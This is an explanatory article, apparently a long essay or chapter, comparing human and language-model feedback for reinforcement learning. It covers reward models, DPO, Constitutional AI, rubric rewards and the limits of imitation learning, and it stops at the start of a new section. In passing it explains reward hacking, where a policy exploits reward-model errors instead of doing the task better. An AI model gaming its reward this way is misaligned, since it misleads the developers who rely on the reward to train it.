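# Using language models instead of people to supervise reinforcement learning: cost, consistency and knowledge

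## How reinforcement learning is supervised, and how a language model can take over

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. In an arcade game, the reward can be the score. Most of the work people want from a language model has no score. For example, nobody has a formula that separates a faithful summary from a misleading one. The reward then has to come from judgment, which for years people supplied, often contractors who wrote example answers or compared a model's attempts.

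Large language models now do much of this judging. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgments behind the reward, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model makes them. Advocates of AI feedback say it is cheaper, faster and more consistent than human feedback, and draws on more knowledge than human raters have. Whether they are right depends partly on which part of the training process the language model takes over, because what people still have to supply varies a good deal from one arrangement to another.

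### A task and its terms

One example is summarising Reddit posts, the task on which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested feedback training at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first real date, which is tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and doesn't know what to bring. A summary must be under 48 tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes) and give someone who won't read the post a fair idea of what it says.

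The model in training is the *policy*. Formally, it is a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Here $x$ is the post and $y$ is a summary. In the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The policy sees one post, writes one summary token by token, and gets one *reward* at the end for the whole summary.

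A *demonstration* is an example of the behaviour wanted. Reddit supplies these free of charge, since many people end a long post with their own short version. The young man's version mentions the beach and his terror but describes the outing as a first date after three years in a relationship, which blurs the point that he has never been on a date before. A model that had learned to copy such summaries produced one that left out both the nerves and the fact that this was a first date. A model that had also learned from human comparisons kept the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. A rater who reads the post and the last two summaries, and picks the fuller one, has produced a *preference label*: a record of which of two attempts a rater judged better. (Stiennon and colleagues picked this post for its brevity, so it illustrates the terms and proves nothing about the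 methods.)

### The human pipeline

The idea of learning a reward from comparisons reached modern neural networks through games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which looked better. Each answer took three to five seconds, but the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to rate in full. They therefore trained a second network to predict the human choices and used its predictions as the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip, which are hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

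In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the method into the three-step recipe that most later work starts from. They used it to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, and about 40 contractors supplied the judgments.

The first step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Contractors wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of each token in those answers. The resulting policy behaves roughly as an assistant should, which makes it a good enough starting point for its attempts to be worth comparing.

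In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A list of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. People also often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch, as Liu and colleagues observe.

These comparisons train a *reward model*. It is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next token removed and a single numerical output in its place. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ it returns a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Write $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Training then minimises the pairwise logistic loss

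$$
\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .
$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first response wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and it works much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the reward model scores the fuller summary 1.2 and the thinner one 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the fuller summary is about 73%. If the rater did prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other. Because the formula uses only the gap, the scores have no natural zero, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted them to make the contractors' demonstrations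 average 0.

This formula assumes that a rater's mistakes are random and become more common as two responses get closer in quality. Christiano and colleagues also had to include a 10% probability that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is plain. Neither the formula nor this addition accounts for a rater who errs in the same direction every time, so the reward model learns that error as part of what makes a response good.

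In the third step the policy practises. It receives a prompt, writes a response, gets the reward model's score and shifts its probabilities accordingly. The objective is

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right],
$$

where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the summary forfeits 0.23 points of reward. The policy should make such a move only where the reward model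 rates the summary at least that much higher.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable for very different responses, and a policy trained to raise its score will find responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward through errors in the signal instead of doing the task better. For their final models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term for ordinary next-word training so that the policy would not lose older skills. Both projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

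The recipe worked well enough to become the standard. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. There is also a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same objective: the best possible policy under the penalty has the form

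$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),
$$

so the reward of a response can be recovered from how much more probable the policy has made it, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison of two responses. Put that expression into the pairwise loss and the labels train the policy directly. DPO changes the machinery and leaves the need for preference labels where it was.

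### What there is to take over

The third step needs no human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored every attempt. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, pointed out that RLHF had in this sense already gone part of the way toward supervision by machines. People still supplied the data from which the reward model learned.

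A general-purpose language model can supply the preference labels, with the rest of the pipeline unchanged, or it can replace the reward model and score attempts as the policy makes them, with or without a written list of criteria. It can also write the reward as program code, a method used mostly in games and robotics. A language model that compares, scores or grades another model's attempts is called an *LLM judge*.

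### Preference labels from two tokens

The simplest substitution is to have a language model compare the outputs instead of a contractor. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google for the same Reddit task in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used PaLM 2, a language model that had been trained to follow instructions in general but not to rate summaries in particular. The prompt began with instructions, which in one version filled a page and defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as a manual for human raters would. The post came next, followed by the two candidate summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ended with an unfinished line whose natural continuation was the number of the better summary.

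Lee and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than having it write an answer, and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model puts 45% on "1", 30% on "2" and the rest on other tokens, the label becomes 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. Such a soft label carries more information than a bare choice because it distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one. Bai and colleagues also used soft labels and found that they led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1.

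The order in which the summaries appear can affect the judge's preference, so Lee and colleagues gave it every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. A summary that scores 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second therefore gets 0.6. The researchers also tried having the judge first write a short rationale about the two summaries. The program adds this rationale to the prompt and then reads the probabilities of "1" and "2".

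From here the pipeline continues almost as before. The reward model trains on soft labels, so its loss weights both possible outcomes: with probability $p$ on the first response and a score gap of $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)$, the loss for the pair is

$$
-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta) .
$$

With $p = 1$, this reduces to the formula for human labels. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model this way is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another. The reward model learns to favour whatever the judge tends to favour, and the policy is then trained on the reward model's scores. In human evaluations, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on human labels.

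### Scores from 1 to 10, without a reward model

A reward model becomes outdated as training changes the policy, because it learned from responses the policy produced at the start and the new ones look less and less like them. A developer can periodically collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model, but that takes time. Lee and colleagues proposed a method they call direct RLAIF, which omits the reward model and has the judge score each response as the policy produces it.

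The prompt now contains one summary, and it asks for a score between 1 (awful) and 10 (perfect). Again the program reads probabilities. It takes the likelihood of each of the ten possible scores, rescales them to add up to one, and computes the weighted average

$$
s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \; P(i \mid y, x),
$$

which it then maps onto the range from −1 to 1 for use as the reward. A judge that puts 20% on a score of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8 gives 7.1. The fraction is useful. Many summaries will have 7 as their most likely score, and a policy learns nothing from attempts that all tie; 7.1 against 6.8 gives it a direction.

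Direct scoring keeps the feedback current, but the judge has to run on every attempt. When the language model only labels pairs, it runs before reinforcement learning begins, and Lee and colleagues note that a developer can then use a very large one. With direct scoring, the judge runs during training, and a large model slows training down, so they used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge in these experiments. On the helpful dialogue task, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, and human raters still preferred the trained policy to the untrained one.

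### Constitutional AI

Lee's judge used a description of a good summary. Constitutional AI uses written principles to steer an assistant's conduct, which is harder to describe than summary quality. Bai and colleagues published the method in December 2022, in the paper that introduced the term RLAIF. They wanted to train an assistant, without any human labels about harm, to decline to help with harmful requests and explain why. In place of those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution".

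The first stage uses supervised learning, with no reward. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model complied. They then instructed it to identify what was harmful in its answer, based on one of the principles, and it replied that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. They repeated the critique and rewrite with other principles drawn at random, for four rounds in all. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful. This stage brings the model's behaviour closer to what is wanted, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration.

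In the second stage, the model answers each harmful prompt twice. A separate "feedback model" receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One of the principles begins: "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" As in the summarising example, the probabilities of the two options are used as a soft label. Drawing a new principle for each comparison made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

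The method still depends on people, despite its reputation for removing them from the process. The reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, all from the feedback model, and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, all from human raters. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, the worked examples that showed the models what a critique or a revision looks like, and the principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The model that produced the critiques had been trained to be helpful with ordinary RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that a model can supply the labels for one dimension of behaviour while people supply them for another.

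Comparing the probabilities that the judge model gave to "A" and "B" suited the models of 2022. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that it is now more common to let the judge reason in writing and then state its choice.

### Rubrics

By the mid-2020s, reinforcement learning for language models used two kinds of reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places RLHF beside a newer method that uses *verifiable rewards*. In the newer method, a program checks a mathematical answer against the known result, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This needs no judge, but it works only when a program can check the answer. Much valuable work, including medical advice, has facts that an answer must get right but no single correct wording.

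Rubrics are an attempt to fill that gap. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one particular task, and an LLM judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Lambert dates the rise of the approach to late 2024 and 2025. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave it a plain formula at the data company Scale AI. If a prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

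$$
r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j} .
$$

The division keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. A verifiable reward is the special case with only one criterion, "matches the known answer", which has weight 1.

One medical prompt from Gunjal and colleagues describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount). The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. The table applies five of the prompt's seven criteria to two imagined answers, using the weights that the researchers gave their four categories of criteria in training. Answer A recommends 150 mEq, gives the reasons and warns of overcorrection,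 but doesn't interpret the laboratory values. Answer B interprets the values, applies the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
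| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **3.9 in total** | **3.6 / 3.9 = 0.92** | **1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33** |

The scores rank the answers correctly and by a wide margin, but Answer B, which advises five times the safe dose, still gets a third of the marks. A weighted sum gives essential criteria more weight but never makes them decisive, so an answer can make up for a dangerous error by meeting enough minor criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the judge read the whole rubric and return a single score from 1 to 10, which gave the strongest results overall. They found fixed weights more transparent and easier to control, but brittle and hard to tune.

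In this experiment, language models both wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training shifted the policy toward the ones with higher grades. The expert knowledge came from reference answers given to the models that wrote the rubrics. Stronger language models wrote some of those references, so people can contribute very little to the training signal.

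Rubrics have since been applied to tasks that can also be checked mechanically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds rubric grades to verifiable rewards in mathematics, because a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Grading with a rubric can penalize spurious steps that a simple check would miss.

### The advantages claimed

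Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars for a prompt, and the cost of a label from a leading language model at under a cent. These prices alone don't show that AI feedback saves a developer money. It also has to produce an equally good policy at a lower total cost, which includes the prompts, the checking of the judge, and, with direct scoring or rubrics, the calls to the judge on every attempt.

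Using a language model as the supervisor may also shorten the time from a changed goal to a changed policy, though this needs to be tested. Bai and colleagues' earlier contractors had tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, and their labels probably kept making models evasive after the researchers had changed their minds about evasion. To correct the human labels, the researchers would have had to write new instructions and collect a new round of comparisons. With a constitution, they could reword a principle and run the labelling again, which they did when their policy became too quick to accuse users.

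Rating errors can be random, which is called *noise*, or recur in the same direction, which is called *bias*. Averaging many independent labels reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. Human raters are noisy. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If that is correct, a language model can give the same wrong verdict every time, so showing that its verdicts are consistent doesn't show that it judges well.

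The most ambitious claim is that language models can bring more knowledge to supervision than people do. A contractor can demonstrate only what they can do and compare only what they understand, whereas a language model has been trained on texts about medicine, law and organic chemistry. Lambert says that strong models now write better training answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Bai and colleagues were more cautious. They thought AI supervision might keep pace with policies that outperform people, provided that the supervisor's abilities grow along with the policy's and the supervisor remains faithful to the goals its developers intended.

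## What human demonstrations can and cannot teach

One argument for supervision by language models is that it removes the limits of human demonstrations. A policy that learns by copying people cannot become more skilled than they are, and people can show it what to do in only a small share of the situations it will meet. A large language model has absorbed far more than any of these people know.

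Each step of the argument is partly true, but the gain credited to language models comes largely from other sources. Copying is less limiting than the argument implies, and reinforcement learning can go past that limit with human judges or with no judge at all.

### Go with and without human games

The best-known evidence that copying holds a learner back comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Researchers had given early versions of AlphaGo 100,000 games by top amateurs to imitate, then had them play against themselves and learn from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017).

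In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained the next program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games, giving it only the rules. For each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations, guided by a neural network that rated the possible moves and estimated who would win. Training then brought the network's ratings closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which then supplied better training targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

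That score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's and played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but came to play previously unknown variants more often.

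So copying alone stopped well short of what the network could do, but a program that starts with human games can still surpass human players. The AlphaGo that beat Lee started that way. So did AlphaGo Master, which combined the new algorithm with human games and handcrafted features and won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, so the human games and features may have limited how strong Master became.

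These programs surpassed their teachers because they were rewarded for winning, and the rules of Go determine the winner without relying on human opinion. Their training involved no language model. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, but it supports language-model supervision only to the extent that a language model's judgment of an essay or a diagnosis is as reliable as the result of a Go game.

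### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Lee and colleagues studied a task closer to an assistant's ordinary work, summarising Reddit posts. They first trained a model to imitate the summaries that users had written of their own posts. After reinforcement learning with AI feedback, the model produced summaries that human raters preferred to the users' own 79% of the time, compared with 80% when it was trained with human feedback instead.

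These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the trained policies can outperform skilled human writers. Nobody had chosen the Reddit users for their ability to summarise, and the young man with the date had blurred the main point of his own story. A careful professional writer would have been harder to beat. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries than the copying model, and raters may favour length, but the policies still beat that model when Lee and colleagues adjusted for it.

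The policy trained on human judgments outperformed the human demonstrators by about as much as the policy trained on a language model's judgments did, and when raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each half the time. Something in reinforcement learning from judgments therefore removed the limit set by human demonstrations on this task, and it did so without needing a language model as the judge.

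### When a copy outplays the people it copies

Pure imitation can sometimes beat its sources too, without any reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens and tested it on chess. Suppose a model learns from $k$ players, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfect copy of the whole group reproduces the average

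$$
\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).
$$

If the model draws its moves at random from this average, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. But a developer can lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choices. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, each no more than 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature from its ordinary setting to near zero then raises the model's chance of finding the best move from 40% to nearly 100%.

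Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of online chess games, without giving them the board or the rules. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when sampled at a temperature close to zero. The improvement came mainly from large gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

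A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who often slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who often slips. The vote removes noise but not bias, so if most of the players misjudge a position in the same way, the model will misjudge it too, and with more confidence.

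Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made the same point with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They warn that real mistakes are rarely independent, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do better than any one of its sources if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers, for example, write most of the text about law. It may also be able to answer questions that no single writer could, by combining facts known to different writers.

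This is a problem for the original argument because a language model begins as a copy of text by a very large number of people, and these mechanisms are part of the reason it can know more than any of them. The claim that a language model has more to teach than a human demonstrator therefore relies on exceptions to the claim that a copy cannot exceed its sources. Both claims can hold only if copying one demonstrator, or a few similar ones, imposes a limit that copying a large and varied crowd does not. That is a reasonable position, but the advantage then comes from variety, which a developer could also get by hiring a more varied group of contractors.

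There is also a limit to what a vote can achieve. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions human experts could not devise. AlphaGo Zero did find such solutions, in the form of unfamiliar corner sequences, but it needed millions of games with a real result to find them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT covered a tiny share of what its users might ask, but that isn't necessarily a problem. Most chess positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in a database of a billion games, yet Zhang's models could keep playing because they generalised from similar positions.

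The more serious problem is that skilled people's demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to recover from the edge of the road. A policy that copies the driver will drift a little, reach a position missing from the recordings, and steer worse there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out what this can cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice in a situation the demonstrator would reach, and let the task last $L$ steps. In a bad case the policy is lost after its first departure and gets every later step wrong. A first departure at step $t$ then costs $L-t+1$ mistakes and has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so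 the expected total is at most

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{L} \varepsilon\,(L-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2},
$$

which grows with the square of the length. The general worst-case bound that Ross and colleagues give is $\varepsilon L^2$.

They also cite an example for which the exact number is known. One can picture it as a chain of yes-or-no outputs, each of which depends on the one before, so that a wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. The expected number of wrong outputs is

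$$
\frac{L}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{L+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.
$$

The table shows this formula's results for a policy that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erring at each step if it has made no earlier errors ($\varepsilon = 0.001$).

| Steps in the task | Mistakes if errors did not spread ($\varepsilon L$) | Mistakes in the chain example | Worst-case bound ($\varepsilon L^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
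| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A policy that looks 99.9% accurate on the demonstrator's own path gets more than a quarter of the thousand-step task wrong.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. Then it performs the task itself, and the teacher records the right action for each situation the policy reaches, including those its own mistakes lead to. The researchers add these records to the earlier demonstrations, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat. The training data then includes examples of how to recover from mistakes, such as how to steer back from the edge of the road.

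If the resulting policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it actually reaches, its total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most $u\varepsilon L$, where $u$ is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is easy, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $u = 1$ and the numbers above, the bound for a hundred steps is 0.1 mistakes, compared with 4.7 in the chain. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $L$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

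In one of the two main tests of DAgger, a racing game, the teacher was a person. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, describe a related method for self-driving vehicles, in which a person takes control when the learner goes wrong. A human teacher can therefore address compounding error by teaching the policy in the situations it reaches. The reason to use a language model instead is availability, because few people will sit through every attempt a policy makes and correct it step by step. Lambert describes the equivalent for language models, on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes an answer and a stronger model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer.

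### How far the bound applies to language models

Lambert treats the $\varepsilon L^2$ bound as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. The analogy fits because a model writes its answer one token at a time, sometimes over several thousand tokens, and reads back what it has written. But the bound counts any departure from the teacher's action as a mistake, and text usually offers many acceptable next words. A summary of the young man's post, for example, can begin with the beach or with his nerves. The theory behind the bound also concerns a single choice that is either right or wrong, while language models learn to match probabilities over all possible tokens.

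Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the logarithmic loss, the one used in supervised fine-tuning. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given quality does not have to grow with the length of the task. The proof requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer, that the same policy apply at every step, and that the learner be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and demonstrator did not widen as the task got longer.

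The last condition often fails in practice, for instance when a small model copies a much stronger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that errors can then grow with length again. Even if some setting of the small model's parameters would imitate whole answers quite well, training it token by token can lead to a different setting whose squared error is larger by a factor proportional to $L$. They also proved that no method that simply adds up a loss over the tokens can avoid this in general, even if it consults the teacher during training. A more knowledgeable teacher therefore does not prevent compounding error, and may make it worse if the learner cannot reproduce its answers.

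*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that language models build on their own mistakes. Models were given a list that paired common words with numbers, and at each turn they received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

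To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier part of the conversation. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error did not automatically make later turns incorrect. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this. For models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, at least on this task, earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely.

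### Two changes in one

The argument from limited demonstrations combines two changes to the supervision, replacing demonstrations with judgments and people with a language model.

| | People | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrates** | Fine-tuning on contractors' answers | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers |
| **Judges** | RLHF | RLAIF |

Comparing the top left corner with the bottom right can't show which of the changes was responsible for the improvement. Moving down the left-hand column, from human demonstrations to human judgments, already brings much of the expected benefit. Christiano's contractors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to steer it through one. Judging also covers situations that demonstrations miss, because raters judge the policy's own attempts. For example, a rater may compare two clumsy recoveries that a demonstration would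 not have included.

Meta's developers moved from demonstrations to preference labels within a single project. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that they set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources in favour of higher-quality ones written by their own contractors, and stopped collecting these at 27,540. They compared 180 of the handwritten answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often competitive. They concluded that the annotators' time would be better spent on preference labels, and collected more than a million comparisons. The check was small and done by the developers themselves, but it suggests there is a stage at which people can teach a model little by demonstration and can still judge which of its answers is better.

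Meta's developers collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Before each further round of training, they gathered new comparisons of outputs from the latest version of the model, to keep the reward model from becoming outdated. This follows the same logic as DAgger, except that people judge the model's outputs instead of supplying the correct action.

Human judgment also has limits. Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and recorded how much better it was. On the helpfulness test set, Meta's reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another less often on close pairs. As a policy improves, more of its attempts will be close in quality or differ in ways that only a specialist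 would notice, so an ordinary rater's choice will carry less information.

A language model could notice a wrong dose or a misapplied statute that a contractor would miss. Replacing the contractor with a language model gives the policy access to what many people have written down. That may be far more than the contractor knows, but it is still mostly human knowledge.

### Learning from consequences

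David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that human judgment also limits what a policy can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. A policy trained this way cannot discover a strategy that is better than its raters realise, because they will mark it down.

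In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that rewards should come from the consequences of a system's actions. A health assistant could earn reward from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still supply such a reward if they report an outcome. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better source on how good it is than an expert who has read the recipe. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an example of what this approach makes possible. This mathematics program started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks each step.

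Silver and Sutton direct this criticism at human raters, but it also applies to an LLM judge that scores a training plan before anyone has followed it. The judge may have been trained on more writing about exercise than any coach has read, but if that writing is wrong, the judge will probably be wrong too, and the policy will learn the error. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to get from the first explanation to the second, because reading more of the older texts would not have been enough.

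Silver and Sutton go too far in calling the ceiling on human-rated policies usually "impenetrable". Raters can recognise a good backflip or summary that they could not have produced, so a policy can improve well beyond its raters' own ability before it reaches the limit of what they can judge. Consequences are also harder to use as rewards outside games and mathematics. A health outcome can take years to appear, and measurements such as profit and likes, which Silver and Sutton list as possible signals, can be poor stand-ins for what people want.

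"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that no single measurement is enough for a general assistant. It proposes a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and that changes when the user is dissatisfied. Most of the learning would then come from outcomes, but a person or a model would still have to judge whether a lower heart rate and longer sleep mean that this particular user is fitter.

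## Whether language-model feedback trains models as well as human feedback

A developer who replaces human raters with a language model wants to know how well the trained policy will perform. Much of the published research instead measures how often the language model's labels match people's, which is easier. This agreement is related to the policy's performance, but more loosely than one might expect.

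### Labels, reward models and policies

People who call AI feedback "as good as human feedback" may have any of three measurements in mind.

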